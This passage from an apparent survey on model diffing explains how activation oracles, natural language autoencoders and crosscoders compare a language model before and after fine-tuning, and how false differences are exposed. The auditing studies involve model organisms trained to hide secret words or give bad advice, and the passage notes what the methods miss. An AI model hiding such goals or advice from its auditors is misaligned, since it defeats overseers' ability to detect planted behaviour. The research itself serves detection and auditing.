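Instead of searching a dictionary, a researcher can train a language model to say what a vector means. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) call such models *Activation Oracles*. An oracle is a copy of the model under study with an adapter. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and a question, and the researchers add the vector $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

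$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The oracle learns from about a million questions with known answers. Some are about instructions the model had received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and others require the oracle to give the words before or after the token the activation came from. All the activations come from the original model, so the training data includes no activations from fine-tuned models and no differences between two models' activations.

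Karvonen and colleagues replaced the Activation Difference Lens in Minder's agent with their oracle. They tested it on six models fine-tuned to give bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports. Half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, so that the training would not leave an unrealistically strong trace. The researchers gave the oracle the difference vectors and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. The agent averaged about 2 out of 5, the same as with the lens and slightly better than chat-only approaches. The researchers are unsure whether a higher grade was possible, because a 2 meant identifying the subject of the advice and the added chat data had removed most of the models' wider misbehaviour. The oracle was more convenient than the lens, which needed about 100 trial runs to set the steering strength.

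Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrong and that they did not train it to express uncertainty. Comparing versions adds another problem, because the formula divides by $\lVert v \rVert$ and so discards the size of the difference. The oracle cannot distinguish (0.03, 0.04) from (30, 40). If two checkpoints hardly differ, it would probably describe the tiny difference as fluently as a large one, so an auditor should check the size separately.

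Natural language autoencoders need no questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a model together. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. This reward does not require the text to be true, or even readable. To keep the text in plain language, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of real text, then penalise drifting too far from that starting point. The descriptions still include false details. For example, a description of a passage about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

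Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described single activations from one model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the published autoencoders for four open models to differences between activations. They first checked whether arithmetic on activations carries over into the descriptions. For example, adding the activations for "woman" and "king" and subtracting the one for "man" should produce a description that mentions a queen. Across about 30,000 such analogies, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected word, depending on the model, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

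An autoencoder trained on the original model also has to work on activations from fine-tuned versions of that model. It generally did after light fine-tuning, although reconstruction got markedly worse for Llama 3.3 70B. It failed on a Qwen model that had been trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. A company that retrains its chatbot heavily between releases might therefore need a new autoencoder each time.

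The main test used 20 Taboo organisms for each of the four models, with prompts unrelated to the secret words. The descriptions named the secret most reliably at tokens in the fixed opening of the conversation, before the user's message. Activations there are the same whatever the user writes, so the verbaliser was picking up another constant trace. Within the user's message, most organisms had hit rates below 30% at any given token. Some hits also meant little, because the autoencoder's descriptions included "book" for nearly every organism, including the one whose secret was "book".

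Blasi Núñez and colleagues then compared the methods on three bad-advice versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, using the pipeline from Minder's study. The average grades were 3.55 for the Activation Difference Lens, 3.18 for an activation oracle, 2.67 for the natural language autoencoder and 1.80 for an agent that could only chat. With only three versions tested, the order is uncertain. The oracle scored 4.73 on financial advice but 2.00 on medical advice, where the autoencoder scored 2.80. The autoencoder's descriptions tended to open with remarks about genre, such as a blog-style tone, and mentioned the bad advice only in passing. The agent took the genre remarks for the main finding because they recurred everywhere.

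Training the autoencoder on differences helped considerably with one model but only slightly with another. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded it for naming the secrets of six model organisms and tested it on seven others. The share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B. The reward was for naming the word, and the Qwen descriptions became less likely to mention that the model was hiding something, which is what an auditor of a model's principles would most want to know.

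### The same behaviour from different training

If these methods partly detect how researchers made an organism, two organisms with the same behaviour but different training should differ in how easy they are to read. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained models of about a billion weights to believe false facts about cakes, to prefer Italian food or to bring up submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted them until the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often.

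The most realistic method repeated a stage of the model's original training, in which the model learns to prefer one of two answers, with the quirk added to the data. The researchers compared this with the usual practice of fine-tuning a finished model on examples or documents. For essentially every quirk and model, the quirk was hardest or second hardest to identify in the realistic version, both with activation oracles and with steering. Oracles identified the quirk in 10.8% of attempts on these versions, compared with an average of 41.1% across all the trained model organisms.

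Copying a quirk into a fresh model of a different type, by training it on an organism's answers, also reduced the oracles' success, to 16.3% on average. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual fine-tuning data has an unnatural style, which the copy doesn't pick up because it learns only from the organism's ordinary answers.

Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a quirk. With equal amounts of quirk data and unrelated data, oracle accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. Minder and colleagues had seen traces fade with far less unrelated data. One reason may be that Minder and colleagues kept the number of false-fact documents fixed, so mixing sometimes weakened the models' belief in the false facts, while Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength of the quirk. That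 can't be the whole explanation, because the beliefs weakened only a little in two of Minder's three models. Minder's mixing experiments also covered only false facts, while Szablewski's covered several kinds of training.

Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing each method on model organisms trained in several different ways and reporting how often each one shows its quirk. Their own models were small, with harmless quirks, and even the realistic version changed only one late stage of training. They expect quirks acquired earlier to be even harder to detect.

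## How crosscoders find shared and exclusive features

A crosscoder keeps both models' activations, whereas subtracting one from the other removes whatever they have in common. It learns a single dictionary for the two models, and for each feature it learns what that feature adds to the old model's activations and what it adds to the new model's. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the design in October 2024 to follow features across the layers of a single model, and applied it to two models in the same note.

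### From two activations to one list of features

The training data consists of pairs of activations, $h^{\text{old}}$ and $h^{\text{new}}$, which the two models compute for the same token of the same text. One encoder reads both vectors and computes a strength for each feature $i$:

$$z_i = \max\left(0,\; e_i^{\text{old}} \cdot h^{\text{old}} + e_i^{\text{new}} \cdot h^{\text{new}} + b_i\right).$$

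The crosscoder learns the vectors $e_i$ and the constant $b_i$. A negative total becomes 0, which means that the feature is inactive. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same list of strengths:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{old}} = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\text{old}} + c^{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{new}} = \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\text{new}} + c^{\text{new}},$$

where $d_i^{\text{old}}$ and $d_i^{\text{new}}$ are the feature's decoder vectors and the $c$ terms are constants.

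Suppose each activation has two numbers, the constants $c$ are zero, and on some sentence the old activation is (3, 0) and the new one is (3, 2). Two features can reconstruct both activations. The first has strength 3 and the decoder vector (1, 0) in both models, so it is shared. The second has strength 2, and its decoder vector is (0, 0) in the old model and (0, 1) in the new one. It adds nothing to the old activation and (0, 2) to the new one, so it is exclusive to the new model.

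Each feature has only one strength for both models, which matters for the company with the unchanged rule. If both chatbots represent deception by the same direction, but only the old one activates it before commenting on a weak business plan, no single strength fits both models on that text. According to Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, a crosscoder should ideally learn three features with the same direction in such a case: a shared one for texts where both models use the concept, and an exclusive one for each model for texts where only that model does. The changed use would then appear among the exclusive features, but the crosscoder cannot mark it as an old concept in a new place. Minder and colleagues count this among the method's significant limitations.

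Lindsey and colleagues mention a more direct way to look for features whose use has changed. A researcher can train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the base model, apply it to both models, and check which features are active in only one of them on a given prompt. They suspect the crosscoder is preferable when fine-tuning used a larger share of the total computation, but they did not test when each approach works better.

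### Why the penalty adds the two norms separately

Training minimises the errors in both reconstructions plus a penalty that keeps the list of active features short:

$$\lVert h^{\text{old}} - \hat{h}^{\text{old}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{new}} - \hat{h}^{\text{new}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \left( \lVert d_i^{\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{new}} \rVert \right).$$

The double bars stand for a vector's length, or norm. The penalty multiplies each strength by the norms because the crosscoder could otherwise halve every strength, double every decoder vector, and get the same reconstruction with half the penalty.

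Apart from this penalty, a crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that treats the two activations as one vector of twice the length. Such an autoencoder would instead penalize the norm of the combined decoder vector, $\sqrt{\lVert d_i^{\text{old}} \rVert^2 + \lVert d_i^{\text{new}} \rVert^2}$. Suppose a feature has a norm of 1.0 in the new model and 0.2 in the old one. Shrinking the old vector to zero lowers the sum of the norms from 1.2 to 1.0, but lowers the combined norm only from 1.02 to 1.00. A small leftover vector therefore adds little to the combined norm, and training does little to remove it. The sum penalizes each unit of length equally, however short the vector is, so a vector that hardly helps the reconstruction shrinks to zero, leaving a feature that belongs to only one model.

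Lindsey and colleagues note that the combined norm balances accurate reconstruction and few active features better than the separate norms do, and they suggest using it when nobody needs to find model-specific features. Summing the separate norms can also erase a decoder vector that the old model uses a little, which makes a shared feature look exclusive to the new model.

Many newer crosscoders therefore replace the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. In each batch of training tokens, it ranks all feature activations by $z_i$ times the sum of the two norms and keeps only the largest, for example an average of 100 per token. The norms still affect which activations are kept, but shortening a vector no longer lowers the training loss by itself.

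### Two formulas for the relative decoder norm

To sort features into shared and exclusive ones, researchers compare the norms of their two decoder vectors. The result is the relative decoder norm, a number from 0 to 1, but papers calculate it in two ways. Minder and colleagues use what can be called the difference formula:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{new}} \rVert - \lVert d_i^{\text{old}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_i^{\text{new}} \rVert, \lVert d_i^{\text{old}} \rVert\right)}\right).$$

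The alternative is the simple share, which is one model's norm divided by the sum of both:

$$\frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{new}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{old}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{new}} \rVert}.$$

If a feature's vector has a norm of 0.2 in the old model and 1.0 in the new one, the difference formula gives 0.90 and the simple share gives 0.83. The formulas agree at 0, 0.5 and 1, but a cut-off between those points corresponds to a different ratio of norms in each. With a cut-off of 0.9, a feature counts as exclusive to the new model if its old vector is at most a fifth as long as its new one under the difference formula, or at most a ninth as long under the simple share.

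Kassem and colleagues reverse the scale by using the base model's simple share, so the same feature would score 0.17, and a value near 1 would mean that a feature belongs to the base model. They and Minder's team both credit their formulas to Lindsey and colleagues. The difference formula also appears in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which compares two types of network instead of two stages of training.

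Minder and colleagues use the difference formula to classify a feature as exclusive to the chat model at 0.9 or above, exclusive to the base model at 0.1 or below, and shared between 0.4 and 0.6. The remaining features are left unclassified. The midpoint of 0.5 is not perfectly neutral, because the chat version of Gemma 2 2B has larger activations than the base version, which moves the shared features slightly towards the chat end of the scale.

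### Claude 3 Sonnet and an open replication

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layers of both Anthropic's chat model Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative decoder norms fell into three clear clusters: features exclusive to the base model, features exclusive to the fine-tuned model and shared features. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, which together made up no more than about 1% of the dictionary. Almost all shared features had two decoder vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction, but a few thousand did not.

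Most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable. The researchers found some striking ones, including base-model features for conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, but they describe these examples as cherry-picked. They got better results by starting from tokens of interest and inspecting the features active there, but this method requires an auditor to know which tokens to examine. The same Anthropic group later investigated why exclusive features are hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) report that these features tend to respond to several unrelated things and to be active on many tokens.

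Outsiders could not check the result on Claude because its weights are not public. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and published their crosscoder, which had 16,384 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. They found the same three clusters, and most shared features were again closely aligned. About 225 features were exclusive to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. The researchers did not know whether this asymmetry came from Gemma or from their training set-up.

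The counts also depend on where a researcher sets the boundaries between clusters. Minder and colleagues analysed the same crosscoder and counted 265 features exclusive to the chat model, 98 exclusive to the base model, 14,652 shared and 1,369 that fitted no group.

An average of 81 features were active at a time, and they explained about 78% of the variance in each model's activations. When Kissane and colleagues replaced the models' activations with ones rebuilt from these features, the prediction loss rose by 0.49 for the base model and 0.45 for the chat model. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token fell to a little over 60% of its former value. A change in the remaining 22% of the variance would not appear in the dictionary.

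The researchers looked at only a handful of exclusive features. One from the base model seemed to activate when an assistant begins to respond to an instruction, and one from the chat model at the end of an instruction. The shared features, such as one for the end of an acronym in parentheses, were easier to interpret but less interesting. A second replication on the same two models, *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), came from the research training programme MATS. In it, the chat features that helped least to reconstruct the base model's activations seemed very interpretable.

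### Reading an exclusive feature

A crosscoder's features, like those of any sparse autoencoder, come without labels. To interpret a feature, Minder and colleagues sampled texts on which it was weakly, moderately and most strongly active, formed a hypothesis, and wrote new prompts to test it. One feature exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B reached an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to respond to questions about the model's own experiences more than to the topic of fear. Another reached 52 on a question about the current price of gold and 0 on a question about what determines that price, which suggests that it becomes active when the model lacks the information to answer.

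Labeling thousands of features by hand is impractical, so language models write most of the labels. In Minder's study, Llama 3.3 70B received 30 texts for each feature, ten from each third of the feature's range of activation strengths, and wrote an explanation of the feature. The researchers then tested whether the explanation could be used to pick out new texts that activated the feature. They mixed these with texts on similar subjects that did not activate it, which made the test harder than mixing them with random texts would have. A high score means that the label describes when the feature is active, but not that the feature affects what the model does.

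In steering tests on the cheese-making example described earlier, a feature for harmful requests needed only its highest observed strength, while one for stereotypes worked best at five times its highest observed strength. In both cases, the model first refused and then gave some information about making cheese. The features seem to influence how an answer begins more than the answer as a whole.

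Minder and colleagues also tested many features at once. They took the 3,176 features with the highest relative decoder norms (difference formula) in a BatchTopK crosscoder and split them into an upper and a lower half. They added each half's contributions to the base model's activations and ran the same test that Dumas and colleagues applied to the difference autoencoder. Over nine tokens near the start of the answer, adding the upper half reduced the KL divergence from the chat model by 50%, and adding the lower half reduced it by 6%. In that crosscoder, the relative decoder norm was a good guide to which features matter for behaviour.

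### A study of preference tuning

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to compare the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with a version trained further with SimPO, a method that teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The differences between the two had not been planted for a test. On LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers, the SimPO version scored 20 points higher overall. Correcting for style reduced that gain to 15 points and turned a 10-point gain in mathematics into a 12-point loss. The researchers wanted to know whether the training had improved the model's abilities or mainly its presentation.

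They first trained a crosscoder on the two versions directly, the comparison the company with two chatbots would want. They found no exclusive features. By the difference formula, every feature had a relative decoder norm between 0.1 and 0.9, and most were between 0.3 and 0.6. They suggest that further tuning of a chat model adjusts its preferences without adding new representations. Minder and colleagues had a similar result with BatchTopK crosscoders on two other pairs of models that were already fine-tuned. One pair differed by medical training and the other by reinforcement learning on reasoning. In both pairs, no features were exclusive to the model with the additional training.

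Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each version of Gemma with the base model instead. They also checked that the base model lacked the features they had found, which left 113 features for the ordinary chat version and 92 for the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, described each feature based on the texts that activated it most strongly. It then sorted the descriptions into 30 categories, which formed seven classes.

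| Class | Chat version | SimPO version | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 6.25% (7) | 8.99% (8) | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 16.07% (18) | 21.35% (19) | +32.8% |
| Information processing | 16.96% (19) | 17.98% (16) | +6.0% |
| Format and structure control | 10.71% (12) | 11.24% (10) | +4.9% |
| User interaction management | 14.29% (16) | 12.36% (11) | −13.5% |
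| Specialised capabilities | 28.57% (32) | 23.60% (21) | −17.4% |
| Error handling and quality control | 6.25% (7) | 4.49% (4) | −28.1% |

The researchers published only percentages. The numbers in brackets are the whole numbers of features that reproduce those percentages, out of totals of 112 and 89. The changes look much less impressive as counts. The 32.8% increase in safety features is a change from 18 of 112 features to 19 of 89, and most of it comes from the SimPO list being shorter.

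The changes in individual categories are larger and are based on even fewer features. Instruction following rose by 151.7%, which fits four features compared with two. Hallucination detection (features for spotting made-up information) fell by 68.5%, which fits one feature compared with four. If Claude had put one more SimPO feature in that category, the fall would have been 37%. Features about the model itself fell by 44.1%, from nine to four.

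The researchers report no human check of the labels and no steering. Claude rated its own confidence in each description, and the researchers rely on earlier work for the claim that language models can label features reliably. They acknowledge that they cannot show that the differences in features caused any difference in performance. They did not test whether the SimPO version makes up more information, so the suggestion that it monitors itself less is a hypothesis.

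The LMArena scores are only a loose check on the crosscoder's findings. Chinese and German had the largest gains, which is consistent with the increase in linguistic features. But instruction following had one of the smallest gains, 12 points (8 after the style correction), even though that category had the largest percentage increase in features. Scores for Japanese and Korean fell, and no feature reflected this. Boughorbel and colleagues think the crosscoder's training data may have contained too little text in those languages.

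Each version also had its own crosscoder, so some of the difference between the two lists could come from how the crosscoders were trained and not from SimPO. Training two crosscoders on the same pair of models would show how much the category counts vary by chance.

### Layer, dictionary, text and template

Before training a crosscoder, a researcher has to choose a layer. Most of these comparisons used one near the middle of the model, where Minder and colleagues expected the richest representations. A crosscoder trained on one layer misses changes that appear only in another. Lindsey and colleagues' design can use several layers of both models at once, but this requires more computation. Training on one layer of a model the size of Gemma 2 2B takes about ten hours on a single high-end GPU.

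The dictionary must be large enough to include rare concepts. Kissane's crosscoder had about seven features for every number in an activation, while Minder's had 32, or 73,728 features in total. Using the original penalty, Minder's team found 3,176 features exclusive to the chat model, or 4.3% of the dictionary, compared with 1.6% in Kissane's. Many of those 3,176 features were artefacts of the penalty, so a larger count does not necessarily mean more real differences.

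The choice of text matters, as in any comparison of activations. The usual mixture is half web pages and half LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. When Minder and colleagues compared a chat model with its medical version, they replaced the web pages with 39 million tokens of medical text. Researchers also have to keep the model with larger activations from dominating the training, so Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale both models' activations to the same typical length.

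Deciding whether to use the chat template is harder. Chat models learn from conversations with special tokens that mark the start and end of each speaker's turn, but base models have hardly seen these tokens. Kissane and colleagues found that Gemma's official template often broke the base model, so they used plain labels for the user and the assistant in both models. They suspected that this might hide some features of the chat model. Minder and colleagues used the official template, and 40% of the features exclusive to the chat model in their BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly on the template's tokens. Giving the base model the chat model's activations at those tokens alone brought its predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the upper half of the 3,176 features did. A crosscoder trained without the template may therefore miss the places where much of the chat model's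 behaviour originates.

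## False differences and how they are exposed

Minder and colleagues' crosscoder with the original penalty marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, but most of them represented concepts that the base model's activations also contained. For these features, the crosscoder had either cut the base model's decoder vector to zero or rebuilt the concept from other features. An auditor at the company with the unchanged rule could spend weeks on such a list and wrongly conclude that the new chatbot had acquired concepts the old one already had.

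### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a feature is active at strength 1 on some text, and that its true contribution to the activation has length $s = 1.0$ in the new model and $s = 0.2$ in the old one. For each model, training looks for the decoder norm $b$ that minimises

$$(s - b)^2 + 0.5\,b.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the penalty. Setting the slope to zero gives $b = s - 0.25$, so the new model's norm is 0.75. The old model's would be −0.05, but a norm can't be negative, so it is 0. The total loss is lower there, with an error of 0.04, than at the true value of 0.2, where the penalty would be 0.10.

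The relative decoder norm is now 1, so the feature looks exclusive to the new model even though the old model has it at a fifth of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. The penalty also exaggerates smaller imbalances. If the old model's true strength were 0.5, the difference formula should give 0.75, but shrinkage raises the result to 0.83. Minder and colleagues conclude that the three clean clusters of features in earlier crosscoder studies come from the training loss rather than a meaningful division between the models.

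### Latent Scaling

What the crosscoder cuts from the old model's decoder is still in the old model's activations, so a researcher can look for it there. Minder and colleagues' test, Latent Scaling, takes the feature's decoder vector from the new model and finds the multiple of it that best fits the old model's activations:

$$\beta^{\text{old}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \left\lVert \beta\, z(x)\, d^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}}(x) \right\rVert^2,$$

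where $z(x)$ is the feature's strength on text $x$. The same calculation on the new model's activations gives $\beta^{\text{new}}$, and the result of the test is the ratio of the two. In the example, $d^{\text{new}}$ has length 0.75, so $\beta^{\text{new}} = 1.0 / 0.75 = 1.33$ and $\beta^{\text{old}} = 0.2 / 0.75 = 0.27$. The ratio is 0.2, which is the true relation between the models. The shrinkage of the new decoder vector cancels out.

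A ratio near 0 means the feature is exclusive to the new model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Using $\beta^{\text{old}}$ alone would be less reliable, because features in superposition overlap, so even a truly exclusive feature may fit the old activations slightly.

The ratio combines how strong a concept is with how often it is present. In a simplified case that Minder and colleagues work through, $\beta$ equals the concept's strength multiplied by the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active. A ratio of 0.2 could therefore mean that the old model always represents the concept at a fifth of the strength, or that it represents the concept at full strength in a fifth of the texts. For the company, only the second would be a change in which cases the model treats as deception, so somebody would still have to read the texts to tell which it is.

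### Latent decoupling

The other fault, latent decoupling, can occur even when both models have a concept at the same strength. Suppose both represent deception by the same direction, at strength 1, on the same texts. The crosscoder could learn one shared feature with a decoder norm of 1 in each model, for a penalty of $1 \times (1 + 1) = 2$. It could also learn two features, one with norms of 1 and 0 and the other with norms of 0 and 1. Both would be active on the same texts, for a penalty of $1 \times (1 + 0) + 1 \times (0 + 1) = 2$. The reconstructions are identical, so nothing in the training loss favours the shared feature. If training produces the pair, the auditor sees one concept that the old model seems to have lost and another that the new model seems to have gained.

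Minder and colleagues distinguish the two faults by splitting each activation into the part the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, then applying Latent Scaling to each. The reconstructed part gives the reconstruction ratio, and the missed part gives the error ratio. For the error ratio, they leave the feature's own contribution out of the reconstruction, so whatever the feature explains appears in the error.

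In the shrinkage example, the old model's reconstruction contains nothing along the feature's direction, and the reconstruction error contains 0.2. In the decoupling example, the other feature of the pair reconstructs the concept in the old model, so the reconstruction contains all of the concept and the error contains none of it.

| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Complete shrinkage, as in the example | 0.2 | 0 |
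| Latent decoupling, as in the example | 0 | 1 |
| Truly exclusive feature | 0 | 0 |

### Counting the false features

Minder and colleagues computed both ratios for the 3,176 features on 50 million tokens. They accepted a feature as truly specific to the chat model if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5, and most failed. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as those of shared features, a sign of decoupling, and some had error ratios of up to about 0.5, a sign of shrinkage. They found similar signs in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently.

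They then repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models, this time counting an apparently exclusive feature as false if its ratio was above 0.6. For each pair, they also trained a crosscoder that used BatchTopK instead of the penalty.

| Models compared | Exclusive to the later model, original penalty | Of these, false | Exclusive to the later model, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
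| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The last two rows are closest to the company's situation, because both models in each pair had already been fine-tuned. For those pairs, the original penalty produced almost nothing but false features. The BatchTopK crosscoders produced no exclusive features, so these rows show that BatchTopK avoided false differences but not that it could find real ones.

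BatchTopK helps with each fault for a different reason. It removes the L1 penalty, so training no longer pushes short but useful vectors to zero. It also limits how many features can be active at once. A decoupled pair uses two of those places where a shared feature would use one, so training now favors the shared feature instead of treating the two options as equal.

This limit generally favours shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, is chosen over an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. To remove this bias, they tried choosing the strongest features separately for each model. This produced more apparently exclusive features, but it also increased decoupling, and no more features passed Latent Scaling. The bias therefore seems useful, at least on these models.

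Some decoupled pairs, however, reflect real differences between the models. In the Gemma crosscoder with the original penalty, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a feature exclusive to the chat model and one exclusive to the base model had nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, and in a few they were almost never highly active together. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the two models represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts. A change in how a model interprets "do not deceive the user" could produce the same pattern, so an auditor who discarded every matched pair as an artefact might miss it.

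The BatchTopK crosscoder had no chat-exclusive feature that closely matched a shared or base-exclusive one. The researchers read this as further evidence that it is less prone to decoupling. But when a concept's use changes between the base and chat models, the crosscoder would ideally describe it with a shared feature and an exclusive one that have the same direction. The absence of such pairs therefore also suggests that this crosscoder did not describe any changed use in that way.

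### Testing whether the features carry the behaviour

Latent Scaling shows whether a feature is really absent from the old model, but not whether it matters for what the new model does. To test the latter, Minder and colleagues used the patching experiment described earlier, adding features to the base model's activations and measuring how close its predictions came to the chat model's. On 512 conversations with no features added, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was more than three times as high over the second to tenth tokens of each response as over full responses.

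Replacing the base model's whole reconstruction with the chat model's cut the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens. The figures were almost the same for both types of crosscoder, so both captured about the same amount of the difference in behaviour. The relative decoder norm located that difference only in the BatchTopK crosscoder, where the upper half of the features ranked by that norm cut the early divergence by 50% and the lower half cut it by 6%. In the crosscoder with the original penalty, the upper half did no better than the lower half, and sometimes worse. When the researchers ranked the same features by Latent Scaling instead, the upper half nearly matched BatchTopK's. An auditor who already has a crosscoder of the older type could therefore re-rank its features without training a new one.

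The researchers also tried the reverse, keeping the base model's reconstruction and adding only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. This worked less than half as well as the features over the first nine tokens, but slightly better than the features over full responses. A list of features with no false differences can therefore still miss at least as much of the difference in the models' behaviour as it captures. As in the steering tests, the features mostly account for how an answer begins. If a chatbot opens by promising honest feedback and later praises a weak plan, it might differ from its predecessor mainly in the part that no feature describes.

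### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Dictionaries trained on the same model and text can learn different features if their training starts from different random numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in another and counted it as shared if both their encoder and decoder vectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.7. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. If someone trained one such dictionary on each of two identical copies of that model and counted unmatched features as differences, they would report about 92,000 false differences.

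The features without a counterpart did not look like noise. One had the label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test, while its nearest match in the other dictionary seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. A plausible label therefore does not rule out this kind of false difference.

Paulo and Belrose found that features varied more with the random seed in larger dictionaries and less after longer training. Features also varied more in dictionaries that keep a fixed number of features per token than in those trained with a penalty. BatchTopK works similarly to the fixed-number method, so it might reduce shrinkage and decoupling but make features less repeatable. Paulo and Belrose tested sparse autoencoders for single models, so this may not hold for crosscoders.

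Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this problem for each feature. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and counted how many of the other 95 contained each feature of a given autoencoder. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared almost every time and a smaller group almost never did. Agreement was higher than in Llama, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller models and dictionaries are more stable, though the two teams also used different matching rules.

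The unstable features had little effect individually. Removing them changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when four times as many were removed to make up for how rarely they are active. They also tended to respond to surface details such as parts of words. As a group, though, they occupied roughly the same region of activation space in every run, so the autoencoders seem to have divided the same real region in different ways.

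An auditor could check for false differences by training several crosscoders on the same two models and keeping only the features exclusive to one model that recur across runs. Each crosscoder takes about ten GPU hours to train, so this is practical for small models. If a difference appears in every run but as a different feature each time, the auditor would have to compare groups of features instead of single ones.

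### Representations that drift while behaviour stays the same

A model's internals can also change a great deal without affecting what it does. Neuroscientists call this representational drift when it happens in animals' brains. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed it through the pretraining of OpenCoder-1.5B. For each of 169 elements of Python, such as the "for" loop, he identified the 7,373 neurons (5%) that responded most to it.

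For 16 of these elements, he could measure how well the model predicted tokens that the grammar determines, such as the colon at the end of a loop's first line. The loss on these tokens stopped improving within the first 4% of training, but the sets of neurons for all 169 elements were still changing at the end. Only 14% of the neurons in a set at the 4% mark were still in it at the last checkpoint. Removing the old set from the last checkpoint did not clearly damage the predictions more than removing random neurons did, whereas removing the current set did. An auditor who compared the two lists of neurons would have reported that the model had rebuilt its handling of loops, even though it predicted the same tokens equally well at both checkpoints.

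Some of the turnover in neurons between checkpoints could have been measurement error, so Wilam measured every checkpoint twice, with two sets of prompts drawn from the same design. The two resulting sets of neurons overlapped by 84%, so one would expect a turnover of 16% between two checkpoints even if nothing had changed. Late in training, the turnover over 20,000 to 30,000 steps was 30 percentage points higher than this, so the drift was real. Wilam studied pretraining at a constant learning rate. The drift slowed when the learning rate fell, but the training data changed at the same time. How much drift a short fine-tuning run causes is still unknown.

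The total size of a change in a model's internal activations is a poor guide to how much the model has forgotten. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in masked tokens, on school mathematics problems using two methods. One method moved the activations up to 3.6 times as far from the original model's as the other did, yet it reduced forgetting of ordinary text by 43% to 58% across three tasks.

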